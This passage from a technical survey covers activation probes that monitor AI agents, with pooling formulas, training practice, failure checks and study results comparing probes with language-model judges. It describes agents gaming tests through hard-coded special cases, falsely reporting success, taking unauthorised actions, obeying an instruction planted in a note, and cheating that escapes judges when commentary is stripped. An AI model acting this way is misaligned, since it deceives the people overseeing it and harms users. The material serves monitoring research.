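The choice of token depends first on when the score has to be ready. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reads the last token of the prompt, before the agent has written anything, to predict whether the task needs a tool. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) also reads activations from before the action, and trains one probe to predict whether the agent needs a tool and another to rate the coming call as low, medium or high risk. A monitor that only has to prevent harm can wait to score the command until the agent has written it, because it can still block the command before the software executes it. In step 4 of the example, the probe can then read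 the line with the special case.

Pooling over a step's observation tokens is risky because the probe may respond to alarming text in a web page or log file that the agent only reads. The agent's reasoning and action tokens come later and can carry the relevant information forward. Jiao and Anderson built pairs of runs with identical messages and an identical final action. Only the description of the called tool differed, which made the call safe in one run and unsafe in the other. A direction in the last token's activations ranked the unsafe run above the safe one in up to 98% of pairs. Developers who want to detect malicious instructions hidden in tool output have a reason to include the observation tokens as well.

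How well a single token works seems to depend on which token it is. Chrabąszcz and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.72 from the last token, compared with 0.91 when they averaged over the tokens and 0.925 when they took the maximum. As they moved through the reasoning, the single-token score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. In Jiao and Anderson's pairs, both runs end on the same token after the same action. A single token is therefore probably safest when it is always the same one, such as the marker that closes a tool call. Where text can stop on any word, pooling a few tokens is a simple precaution. *The cognitive companion* (2026) averages the last ten tokens the agent generated.

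### From many tokens to one score

When the probe reads n tokens, it first computes a score z_i = w·a_i for each activation a_i. It then needs a rule for combining them. McKenzie and colleagues compared these six, each followed by adding the constant b and applying the sigmoid:

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | (z_1 + ... + z_n) / n |
| Maximum | max(z_1, ..., z_n) |
| Last token | z_n |
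| Softmax-weighted | Σ z_i·exp(z_i/φ) / Σ exp(z_i/φ) |
| Attention | Σ (v·a_i)·exp(q·a_i) / Σ exp(q·a_i) |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest value of (z_i + ... + z_{i+W−1}) / W |

The softmax rule gives more weight to tokens with high scores, especially when the temperature φ is low. The attention rule learns two lists of weights, q for how much each token counts and v for what it contributes. The last rule averages the scores in each window of W neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average.

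Suppose a step has 200 tokens. On 199 of them z is −2, on one alarming token it is 6, and b is 0. The mean is

(199 × (−2) + 6) / 200 = −1.96,

and its sigmoid is 0.123. Without the alarming token it would have been 0.119, so the alarm has disappeared. The maximum is 6, with a sigmoid of 0.998.

Whether the other rules catch the alarming token depends on their settings. With φ = 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues used, the softmax rule gives 0.14 and misses it. With φ = 1, it gives 0.996. A rolling mean over 40 tokens also gives 0.14, because a rolling mean catches phrases rather than single tokens. If ten neighbouring tokens score 6 and the window is ten tokens long, it gives 0.998. The attention rule catches the token if q picks it out. If q·a is 8 there and 0 elsewhere, and v equals w, the token gets 94% of the weight and the score is 0.996.

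Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer text is more likely to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, a 200-token step has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm and a 50,000-token text has a 99% chance.

McKenzie and colleagues got the best results on their data from the attention, softmax and mean rules, and found that the mean works best when there are few training examples. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens. A cheat like the one in step 4, however, is confined to one line, which favours a maximum or a short window.

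All these rules can run while the agent writes. For the attention rule, Kramár and colleagues show that the monitor only needs to keep two running sums, the fraction's numerator and denominator, and add one term to each per token.

### Fitting the weights

The numbers in an activation can differ greatly in scale, so the developer first standardises them: subtract each number's mean over the training data and divide by its standard deviation. Test data and live data get the same means and deviations. The standard way to fit the probe is then L2-regularized logistic regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

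−(1/n) Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ‖w‖²,

where n is now the number of training steps, y_i is the label of step i and p_i the probe's score for it. The first term penalises confident wrong scores. The second penalises large weights, and it is necessary because an activation has so many numbers. With 4,096 numbers per activation and 2,000 training steps, a linear probe can almost always reproduce any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence that the probe works.

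Jiao and Anderson give a good template for the rest of the procedure. They chose λ, the layer and the pooling rule on validation data split from the training set, refitted the chosen probe on the whole training set, and evaluated it on the test set once. They weighted their examples, which came from six benchmarks, so that the safe and unsafe runs of each benchmark counted equally.

They also raised the mean macro-F1 on Qwen3-4B from 80.7 to 85.4 by averaging several probes, and to 86.2 by combining selected numbers from several layers. Chrabąszcz and colleagues instead train a small probe on each of several layers and learn how to combine the probes' outputs. This matched or slightly beat their single-layer probes and removed the need to search for the best layer.

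Some pipelines fit one probe for all steps, while *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) fits a separate one for each step number. Separate probes can adapt to how activations change during a run. However, only runs that reach step 40 provide training examples for that step's probe, and those runs are unlikely to be typical.

A comparison between simple and elaborate probes is fair only if the simple probe is trained well. In a side experiment on public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while earlier researchers had reached 0.94 with ordinary logistic regression on the same model. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to their training settings, which they had tuned for much larger probes. The performance of elaborate probes also depends on their random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the version with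 the lowest validation error, but the choice of design mattered far more than the starting weights.

### Keeping tasks apart

All runs of the same task, including all their steps, must go into the same part of the data. With ten runs per task and a random 80/20 split by run, nearly every test run has another attempt at its task in the training set. The probe can then score well by memorizing which tasks the agent tends to fail. Tasks that share a repository or a template may need to stay together for the same reason.

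Test data can easily overlap with training data by accident. Kramár and colleagues made long test prompts by embedding short harmful requests in large amounts of code. When they compared the requests with their training data, 1,711 of 2,147 matched, so they excluded those prompts from the test.

Even when the data is split by task, a probe may be responding to how hard an unfamiliar task looks, and only comparing runs within one task can reveal this. Splitting by task also shows little about how the probe will do on new kinds of work. When Jiao and Anderson held out an entire benchmark at a time, the macro-F1 of their basic probe on Qwen3-4B fell from 80.7 to 62.6. The multi-layer version fell from 86.2 to 65.7, a drop several times larger than the gain from the refinements.

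### Training on short inputs and testing on long ones

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed study of how prompt length affects probes. They trained probes to detect cyberattack requests in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks (under 10,000 tokens), 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The long harmless prompts in the test set averaged over 900,000 tokens, mostly code from public repositories. The long attacks were built similarly, with the harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

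The simplest design was a linear probe with the mean rule. A variant was trained the same way but, in use, took the maximum of a moving average of the token scores, m_j = 0.5·z_j + 0.5·m_{j−1}. The other designs first passed each activation through a small neural network, giving y_j. The attention probe then applied several copies of the attention rule in parallel, called heads, each with its own q and v, and added up their results.

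The researchers' own designs limit how far a long text can dilute a short signal. MultiMax replaces the weighted average in each head with a maximum:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j).

The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to generate about 2,500 more designs. The best of these also used maxima over tokens.

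Each probe's threshold came from validation data. The weighted error in the last column covers nine test sets, including multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Design | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
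| Linear, maximum of moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, switched to MultiMax in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

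The mean probe caught most short attacks but almost no long ones. Attention did little better because the alarming token's weight is diluted in long texts. If the 200-token example grows to 200,000 tokens, that token's share of the weight drops from 94% to 1.5%, and the score falls back to about 0.13. The designs based on a plain maximum caught nearly every long attack but raised many false alarms, and more heads meant more chances for false alarms. Rolling attention avoided both problems without any long training examples. AlphaEvolve's design was also trained only on short texts, but its search used some long ones to decide which designs to keep.

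The attention probe's weighted error was only 3.53%, even though it missed seven out of eight long attacks, so the weighted error alone would have hidden the problem. The results also depend on the threshold. With less weight on missed attacks, the share of long attacks missed rose to 10% for rolling attention and to 30% for AlphaEvolve's design.

Training on long inputs also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers chose rolling attention for their further experiments. It beat the older designs by a statistically significant margin but did not differ significantly from AlphaEvolve's design. It still missed 26% of the multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, so a design that handles long inputs can still fail when inputs change in other ways.

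An agent's context goes from short to long within a single run, growing from 1,000 tokens to 50,000 in the 50-step run from the cost estimates. If the probe averages over the whole context, the latest step makes up only 2% of the average by the end of that run. If it takes the maximum instead, one alarm at step 4 keeps the score high until the end, whatever the agent does afterwards. Kramár and colleagues tested only inputs and did not study when to flag a model partway through its work, so their figures do not apply directly to agents.

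The simplest remedy is to pool only the tokens of the current step. Lu and colleagues tested this on written reasoning, giving later tokens in the step more weight, so that the last counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. Replacing an average over all tokens so far with this method raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.88 on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.81 to 0.87 on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.90 to 0.93 on a distilled DeepSeek model.

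Pooling by step removes the dilution, but activations still change as the context grows. On the Llama model, AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the reasoning to about 0.82 in the last third. At a fixed threshold, the probe caught about a third of early errors and over 80% of late ones, partly because errors were more common in late steps. Training data should therefore include late steps from long runs, which remains practical if the developer saves only each step's own tokens.

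### Faults and their signs

Most faults in a probe leave its headline accuracy looking good. The checks below need only the saved activations or a few replayed runs.

| Fault | Sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The probe tracks run length | Scores climb steadily in harmless runs; step number and token count alone predict the label almost as well | Add long harmless runs; compare good and bad steps at the same step number |
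| It tracks the tool's name | All calls to one tool score high, and AUROC drops towards 0.5 among calls to that tool | Include safe and unsafe calls to each tool; rename the tool in a replay and see whether the score moves |
| It reacts to any edit of the context | The score changes when the developer alters the description of a tool the agent never calls, a control that Jiao and Anderson used | Add training pairs that differ only in what makes the step bad |
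| It relies on giveaway words | A classifier that sees only word counts does as well | Remove the examples that such a classifier finds easy, as McKenzie and colleagues did |
| It has memorised tasks | Accuracy falls sharply when the split is by task instead of by run | Keep all runs of a task, and near-copies of it, together |
| It has inherited the judge's mistakes | Where judge and people disagree, the probe sides with the judge | Correct the judge's instructions and relabel |
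| It reads the answer | Scores are almost perfect, and collapse when the reading point moves one token earlier | Check that no test result or verdict precedes the reading point |
| Long text drowns the signal | Harmless padding lowers the score of a bad step | Pool within the step or over short windows |
| Long text triggers false alarms | Harmless padding raises the score of a good step | Replace the single-token maximum with a window; use fewer heads |
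| Replay differs from live use | The same run gets different scores live and in replay | Compare the tokens, the turn markers and any shortening of the context |
| The pipeline leaks labels | A probe trained on shuffled labels still beats 0.5 on test data with the true labels | Look for duplicates and for standardisation or layer choice that used the test data |

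## How well probes flag risky or cheating steps

A probe that passes all these checks can still be less accurate than the judge it would replace. Researchers have compared the two on chat conversations and on finished agent runs, but rarely on single steps, which are what an agent monitor has to assess. Those comparisons still show which kinds of evidence a probe picks up and how much it depends on training data that resembles the test data.

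### High-stakes conversations

Activation monitoring grew partly out of work on truthfulness. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to detect false statements, but a year later Levinstein and Herrmann showed that these probes failed simple tests of generalisation. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used linear probes to detect strategic deception, and McKenzie and colleagues credit them with showing that this works reliably across varied datasets. That same year, McKenzie and colleagues tested probes for a broader property, whether a conversation could lead to serious harm, and compared them with language-model judges of several sizes.

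The probes scored whole conversations, not individual agent steps. The researchers trained them only on synthetic examples from GPT-4o, then tested them on 6,461 examples from six outside datasets. These datasets covered assistant chats, red-teaming prompts, medical records, doctor-patient conversations, mental health, and tool use. Half of the examples were high-stakes. The judges were Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned some of them on the same synthetic data and prompted others. Each prompted judge's score was the relative probability it gave to a continuation calling the conversation high-stakes, compared with one calling it low-stakes.

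The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, better than the 1-billion-parameter judges, both versions of Gemma-3-12B, and a prompted Llama-3.1-8B. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the two largest prompted judges, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, did better than the probes. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B, so prompting that model directly worked better than probing it.

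The judges' advantage was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the best judge caught 55% of high-stakes cases and the best probe caught 43%. Even the prompted Llama-3.1-8B overtook the probes at this rate. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the judges could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

The probe improved a lot with labelled examples from the target datasets. Just 32 examples helped, and with more, the probe overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. However, the researchers did not fine-tune any judge on the same examples, and a judge might gain as much from them.

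Hand-written test prompts showed that the probe responded partly to wording and tone. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". A dangerous request could score lower if it included jokes, respectable wording (as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering"), or a harmless opening such as a request for a travel itinerary. An agent's context contains many words that could cause similar errors. For example, build logs report "fatal" errors and "killed" processes when nothing dangerous has happened.

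GPT-4o labelled the test data as well as the training data. The researchers compared its labels with their own on part of the data and found substantial agreement, sometimes higher than the agreement between two people. GPT-4o had access only to the text, so if a probe had detected something that the text didn't show, the detection would have counted as an error. The benchmark can therefore show whether a probe matches a reader of the text, but not whether it can do better than one.

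### Unsafe tool calls

Agents can also cause a kind of harm that is not visible in any single message. Jiao and Anderson describe an agent asked to reconcile an invoice. It pays the right vendor the right amount, although the user had authorised only a review. They call this unsafe tool use and distinguish it from harmful content, which is visible in the request or the action itself.

The probes were trained on six benchmarks with 9,487 agent runs, 3,996 of them unsafe. Each label applies to a whole run. The probes were compared with three guard models, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard and LlamaGuard3 are made for moderating text, while AgentDoG is made for agent runs. The table gives mean macro-F1 over the six benchmarks.

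| Monitor | New runs from the training benchmarks | Benchmark left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B, as released | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B, as released | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG-4B, as released | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| Multi-layer probe on Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Multi-layer probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4 | 63.5 |
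| Qwen3-4B, fully fine-tuned | 84.2 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fully fine-tuned | 85.8 | not tested |

The probes have an advantage in the middle column because they were trained on other runs from the same benchmarks and the guards were not. The guards also did poorly partly because their thresholds were badly set. On one benchmark, every run Qwen3Guard flagged was unsafe, but it flagged fewer than 1% of the unsafe runs. When Jiao and Anderson chose a new threshold for each guard on each benchmark, AgentDoG's score rose to 65.5, still 15 points below the linear probe on Qwen3-4B.

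Most of the remaining gap seems to come from the training data, not from reading activations. Fully fine-tuning the same two models on the same runs to answer "safe" or "unsafe" in words gave scores of 84.2 and 85.8, about four points better than the linear probes and roughly level with the multi-layer ones. The linear probes took about a sixth of the time to train. A developer with thousands of labelled runs could therefore expect a small fine-tuned judge to be about as accurate as a probe, but slower to train than a linear one.

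On benchmarks left out of training, the probes lost most of their lead, and the linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored below AgentDoG. The averages also hide some failures. On TraceSafe, which has nearly equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, the multi-layer probe on Qwen3-4B scored 48.3, while random guessing would score about 50. The guards did no better there.

Because the probes read a separate model's activations, they could also monitor runs by GPT-4o and o3-mini, whose activations were not available. On the benchmark that included those agents, the linear probe beat the best guard by more than 24 points. But the study cannot show whether an agent's own activations reveal more than its text does.

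Jiao and Anderson also scored two unsafe runs piece by piece, as a step monitor would. In one, the user asked for a note about a budget, and the note contained an instruction to email a week of search history to an outside address. The probe's score rose from 0.31 after the user's request to 0.98 once the agent had searched for the note, well before the agent sent the email.

In the other run, a patient asked an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changed them without authorisation. The probe's score was 0.81 after the request, before the agent had done anything, and 0.90 at the unauthorised change. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would have stopped this agent before its first action, but it might also have stopped an agent that was about to refuse. This error is possible because the probe was trained on whole runs, so anything that makes a bad ending more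 likely, including the user's request, can raise the score.

### False reports of success

Xu and colleagues trained a probe to detect false reports of success from the agents' own activations, so it is closer to the monitor a developer would build. The labels again apply to whole runs. The agents faced tasks that were impossible because of a broken file reader, a file with irrelevant content, a decoy file next to the real one, a failed download, or a source that did not exist. A run counted as honest if the agent admitted the problem or disclosed a substitute source in its final report.

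The dataset has 3,210 runs by three agents, and 940 of the runs contain false reports. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored each run based on the task, the files and different amounts of the run. The table shows AUROC on tasks that the probe was not trained on.

| Monitor and what it sees | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, final answer | 0.804 | 0.793 | 0.780 |
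| GPT-4o-mini, answer and last 30% of run | 0.825 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
| GPT-4o-mini, answer and full run | 0.806 | 0.723 | 0.787 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, final answer | 0.761 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, answer and last 30% of run | 0.838 | 0.825 | 0.831 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, answer and full run | 0.844 | 0.806 | 0.838 |
| Probe | 0.923 | 0.909 | 0.934 |

The probe had the highest AUROC for every agent. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 83% to 88% of the false reports, and 22% to 27% of the runs it flagged were honest. Its lead was smaller on the F1 score, which depends on the threshold. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's F1 was 0.791 and the best judge's was 0.766.

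The mix of tasks makes these figures hard to interpret. Every false report comes from an impossible task, while 1,431 of the 2,270 honest runs come from solvable tasks that GPT-5.5 wrote for the dataset. Suppose a monitor could only tell impossible tasks from solvable ones. It would rank every false report above those 1,431 runs and tie with the other 839, so its AUROC would be

(1,431 + 0.5 × 839) / 2,270 ≈ 0.82,

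about as good as the judges, without any information about honesty.

If the test data had the same mix of tasks as the whole dataset, the probe's overall scores imply an AUROC among the impossible tasks of at least about 0.74 for Qwen3-8B, 0.78 for Qwen3-14B and 0.83 for Gemma. These minimums assume that the probe separated the solvable tasks perfectly. If it didn't, its AUROC among the impossible tasks must have been higher. So the probe does seem to detect something about honesty, but probably less well than 0.92 suggests.

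Another result suggests that the probe relies partly on the task. Leaving out the first step's activations, one of the three parts the probe combines, lowered AUROC from 0.923 to 0.871 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.934 to 0.885 for Gemma. Xu and colleagues argue that the first step records what the user asked for, which a monitor needs to judge whether the agent did it. That is plausible, but a probe would also learn the type of task from the first step.

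The probe transferred well to new system prompts but unevenly to new tasks. When the researchers trained it without one of their three system prompts and tested it on that prompt, AUROC stayed close to 0.9 or higher. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC was also 0.902 on PDF tasks when the training data contained none, but it was 0.498 on web-retrieval tasks, which is no better than guessing. Adding four labelled web examples for each combination of system prompt and outcome type raised it to 0.842. A developer who gives an agent a new kind of work should expect to label some runs before relying on the old probe.

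Xu and colleagues also ran the probe at every step. In runs that ended with a false report, the average score was already elevated during the work, and for Qwen3-8B it was high almost from the start. This early warning is useful if the agent is already heading for a false report, but less so if the probe is only detecting that the task is impossible, because an honest agent given the same task would also score high. Comparing these runs with honest ones cannot show which explanation is right, because the average for honest runs includes solvable tasks.

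### Single steps in a game with cheats

In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) tested a monitor on individual steps. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks, and added actions that earn reward without doing the task, such as choosing an easy grader. The agent has to name its action, so a program can identify exactly which steps are exploits without relying on a judge's opinion.

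To get agents that cheat, the researchers fine-tuned versions of the same model on different proportions of reward-hacking examples, from 0% to 100%. They took the monitor from *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), a study of ordinary text generation. In this monitor, a sparse autoencoder, which is a type of neural network, converts each activation into a large set of features. A linear classifier then uses those features to give each token a score between 0 and 1. The classifier was trained to distinguish the 0% model from the 100% model, with no examples from the models trained on mixtures.

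The researchers then tried to predict from one step whether the next action would be bad. They fitted a logistic regression to summaries of the token scores from the agent's reasoning, such as their mean and their trend near the end. For Qwen, the model with the fullest results, the AUROC was 0.769 for exploits but only 0.565 for the broader category of bad actions, which includes invalid moves and moves that undo progress.

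Other signals helped with the broad category. One was entropy, which measures how unsure the model is by how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy alone gave 0.601. Combining it with the activation scores and facts about the situation, such as the step number and the previous action, gave 0.667. For exploits, the same combination gave 0.756, slightly below the activation scores alone, but the activation scores and entropy together did best on the precision-based measure the researchers prefer.

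Only 184 of the 7,322 steps were exploits. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest activation-based risk caught 68% of the exploits, so about 125 of the 1,464 flagged steps, or one in twelve, were exploits. This might be good enough for choosing steps to examine further, but a monitor that halted the agent at every flag would be unusable.

The averages for the different models show why a high score did not always mean that an exploit came next.

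| Reward-hacking share of training data | Steps | Mean activation score | Steps with an easy-grader action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,786 | 0.495 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 609 | 0.816 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 609 | 0.283 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 609 | 0.894 | 22.5% |
| 100% | 2,709 | 0.966 | 1.0% |

The 100% model, trained only on reward hacking, had the highest score but almost never cheated, while the 10% model had the lowest score and cheated more often. Wilhelm and Kao report exploit rates of 45% for the 50% model and 1.9% for the 100% model. These rates appear to count each easy-grader action twice, under two headings, because only the rates in the table match the 184 exploits in their prediction data. Both sets of rates show the same pattern.

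Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as a sign of a general disposition to cheat, which leads to cheating only when the agent has an opportunity and takes it. A simpler explanation also fits the facts. The classifier learned to tell which of two models had produced an activation, so a high score means that the activation resembles those of the reward-hacking model. The classifier's training labels did not distinguish that model's cheating steps from its ordinary ones. A probe trained on steps labelled as cheating or ordinary could behave quite differently.

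Some evidence suggests that the activations also distinguish steps within one model. For the 50% model, the activation scores alone predicted exploits with an AUROC of 0.834 under one limit on reasoning length, but this was the best of several settings and is based on 39 exploits. When the researchers shifted the activations away from the reward-hacking direction while the agent worked, the mixed models cheated less in some settings. This suggests that the direction has some influence on behaviour and is not only a by-product of fine-tuning.

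The results from WebShop, a simulated online shop, include too few bad purchases to add much evidence. The AUROC for predicting a bad purchase was 0.596 for Qwen, based on 30 bad purchases, and 0.649 for Llama, based on 12.

Wilhelm and Kao did not compare the monitor with a judge. In ALFWorld, a judge that saw the chosen action would easily recognize the cheat, because the action was called "choose easy grader". The probe had the harder task of predicting the action one step in advance. Real cheats, like the special case in the `parse_date` run, are less clearly named.

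### Evidence that only one of them uses

Jiao and Anderson provide the clearest case of a probe detecting what a text monitor missed. They tested guard models on matched pairs of agent runs, one safe and one unsafe, that differ only in the description of the tool the agent calls. The guards' own scores ranked the unsafe run first no more often than chance, but a direction in their activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. This means the guards had processed the difference, but it did not affect their verdicts.

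The guards also distinguished harmful from harmless content reasonably well, ranking over 70% of pairs correctly. In the activations, the direction for harmful content was almost at right angles to the one for unsafe tool use, and each direction was worse at detecting the other kind of harm. The guards' verdicts followed the harmful-content direction much more closely. A probe can use both directions, but only if its training data includes both kinds of harm. A probe trained only on dangerous requests therefore can't be relied on to detect unauthorised payments.

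The guards may not have been wrong about these pairs. In one example, an agent logs in to Twitter with the user's name and password. The only difference in the run labeled unsafe is that the tool's two parameters are named "u" and "p" and have no descriptions. The benchmark counts this as unsafe because the agent can no longer be sure which field is for the password. But the action is the same in both runs, and nobody ran it to see whether anything went wrong. A careful reviewer might call both runs safe. The probe learned the benchmark's definition from examples that the guards didn't have.

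A probe might also help when the agent's text hides what it is doing. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of 3,632 runs in which agents exploited faulty tasks, measures how much a judge, GPT-5.4, relies on that text when scoring runs for suspicion. With the agent's full reasoning, GPT-5.4 separated the exploits from 2,352 legitimate runs with an AUROC of 0.97 and caught 82% of the exploits at an FPR of 5%. With all the agent's commentary removed, leaving only its tool calls and their results, AUROC fell to 0.92 and GPT-5.4 caught 44%.

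In another version, they rewrote the reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking but kept the technical actions. This hurt detection most for exploits that resemble ordinary work, such as replacing the required algorithm with a simpler one. The special case in step 4 of the `parse_date` run looks similarly ordinary. A judge can easily recognize the cheating if the agent writes "I'll hard-code this date to get the test to pass", but if it writes "handle legacy format", the judge has to infer the purpose from the code and the earlier failure.

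Activations may provide a second source of evidence in such cases. *Breaking Bad* (2026), a study of the internal states that precede reward hacking, cites work by Bergen and colleagues in which probes caught hacks that monitors of written reasoning had missed. It also notes that hacks driven by a state resembling desperation can leave no emotional trace in the text. *Terminal Wrench* did not include a probe, so it is unknown whether one would have found the exploits that GPT-5.4 missed. A probe trained on runs with candid reasoning might depend on the same open statements as the judge and, like the judge, fail without them. Testing the probe on runs that the agent produced without commentary would settle this. Deleting the commentary afterwards and replaying the rest would give activations that the agent never had.

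Judges do better when catching the problem requires comparing documents. In one run from Xu and colleagues, the user asked for the final ingredient named in a presentation about the Alchemist's Stone. The slides contained only random filler, but the agent answered "Philosopher's Stone" without saying so. The probe gave the run a score of 0.0004, which means near certainty that the run was honest. A judge with the slides in its prompt could check them and find that the answer is missing.

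A judge can also apply a new rule, such as a ban on editing test files, as soon as a developer adds it to the judge's instructions. A probe first needs labelled examples of the forbidden edits. It also flags steps without explaining why, whereas a judge can give a short explanation with each flag. That can save a lot of time for someone who reviews dozens of flags a day, even if the explanation doesn't always reflect how the judge reached its score.

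### Would a better judge win?

In each study where a probe did well, the judge may have been too weak or poorly instructed. The evidence from conversations supports this objection. McKenzie and colleagues tried a variety of prompts for each judge, and the largest judges beat probes trained only on synthetic data. By contrast, Tillman and Mossing found that some probes on GPT-4o beat prompting. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because their own prompts were better optimised and because Tillman and Mossing trained on real data closer to the test.

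In their study of false reports by agents, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge the runs, although a stronger model, GPT-5.5, was available and wrote their solvable tasks. Instructions also made a large difference. For the label check in which GPT-4o-mini agreed closely with people, the researchers told it that the tasks were impossible, explained how each kind failed, and gave it detailed rules for what counts as an honest report. With these instructions, GPT-4o-mini identified 97% of the false reports on Qwen3-14B's impossible tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the honest ones. It did far better than it had as an ordinary judge, although it saw only the final answer and the material supplied with the task.

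This check shows that GPT-4o-mini can recognise a false claim when given the facts. Its difficulty as a judge was establishing what had happened during the run. A judge that could open the files or rerun a command might overcome much of that difficulty, though it would cost more to run. The check does not show that better wording alone would have beaten the probe, because the instructions stated that the agent could not have succeeded, which is information no monitor has in ordinary use. It also left out the solvable tasks, where a judge with the same instructions would probably have flagged many successful agents as lying.

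Showing the judge more of the run did not always help. For Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC fell from 0.793 with the final answer to 0.723 with the full run. Xu and colleagues suggest that error messages and abandoned drafts distract the judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better when it saw part of the run, but seeing the rest added little or nothing. GPT-5.4's AUROC of 0.97 in *Terminal Wrench* suggests that a stronger model might handle the full run better, but the runs and the definition of misconduct were different, so that figure is not directly comparable with the probe's 0.92.

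Jiao and Anderson left general-purpose judges out of their comparison because, they argue, the result would depend on the instructions, the amount of reasoning and the surrounding software, so any one test would cover only one set-up. They also cite earlier work on R-Judge, one of their benchmarks, in which simple prompting did not reliably improve judgements of risk. These are real difficulties, but a developer deciding whether to replace a judge still has to choose a set-up and needs to know how it compares with probes. The closest comparison in the study is with fine-tuned models, which matched the best probes.

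On present evidence, a strong judge with good instructions is the safer choice for unfamiliar tasks, while a probe can match or beat a cheap judge on tasks like those it trained on. None of these studies compares a probe with a current frontier judge on the same labelled steps. For the coding agent, such a test would use a few hundred steps from tasks that neither monitor has seen, labelled by people as cheating or honest work. The probe would train on all of the labelled training examples, and the judge would get some of them in its instructions. The test would also need runs in which the agent cheats without announcing it, because the judge in *Terminal Wrench* lost most of its accuracy on such runs.

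## Predicting from activations whether a run will succeed

A step can break no rule and still ruin a run, for example when the agent edits the wrong file. Detecting such a step requires an estimate of value, the chance that the agent will succeed from its current position. A developer can use this estimate to stop hopeless runs early. The change in value across a step also shows how much the step helped or hurt.

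### Value and step credit

Let s be everything the agent has received and produced so far, a its next action, and r the final reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The state value is

V(s) = E[r | s],

the share of runs that would succeed if the current agent continued from s many times. The action value is

Q(s, a) = E[r | s, a],

the share that would succeed if the agent first took action a and then continued as usual. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the agent might take, weighted by how likely it is to take them. The credit for a step, called its advantage, is Q(s, a) − V(s).

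Suppose a coding agent fixes a certain bug in half of its attempts. The bug affects two functions in one file.

| Step | V before | Q of the action | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the right file | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 2. Repairs only one function | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| 3. Rereads its change, repairs the other function and submits | 0.25 | 1.00 | +0.75 |

Before step 2, the agent is equally likely to repair both functions (Q = 0.95) or only one (Q = 0.25), so V is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.60. The three credits add up to 0.50, which is the final reward minus the value at the start. Credits always add up this way if each action has a predictable effect, because the value after one step is then the value before the next. If a download can fail at random, part of the change in value is due to luck.

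Labeling every step with the outcome of its run would give all three steps a label of 1, including the incomplete repair in step 2. For an agent that always rereads its edits, that incomplete repair would have barely lowered the chance of success.

### A separate model that scores steps

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, similarly argue that a web agent's wrong click is often harmless because the agent can go back. They therefore train a process reward model, which scores each step, to estimate Q instead of judging whether the step was correct. This model processes the run separately from the agent, so it takes far more compute than a probe.

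Its loss has two terms. If M_t is the model's score for step t and Q̂_t is the label, they are

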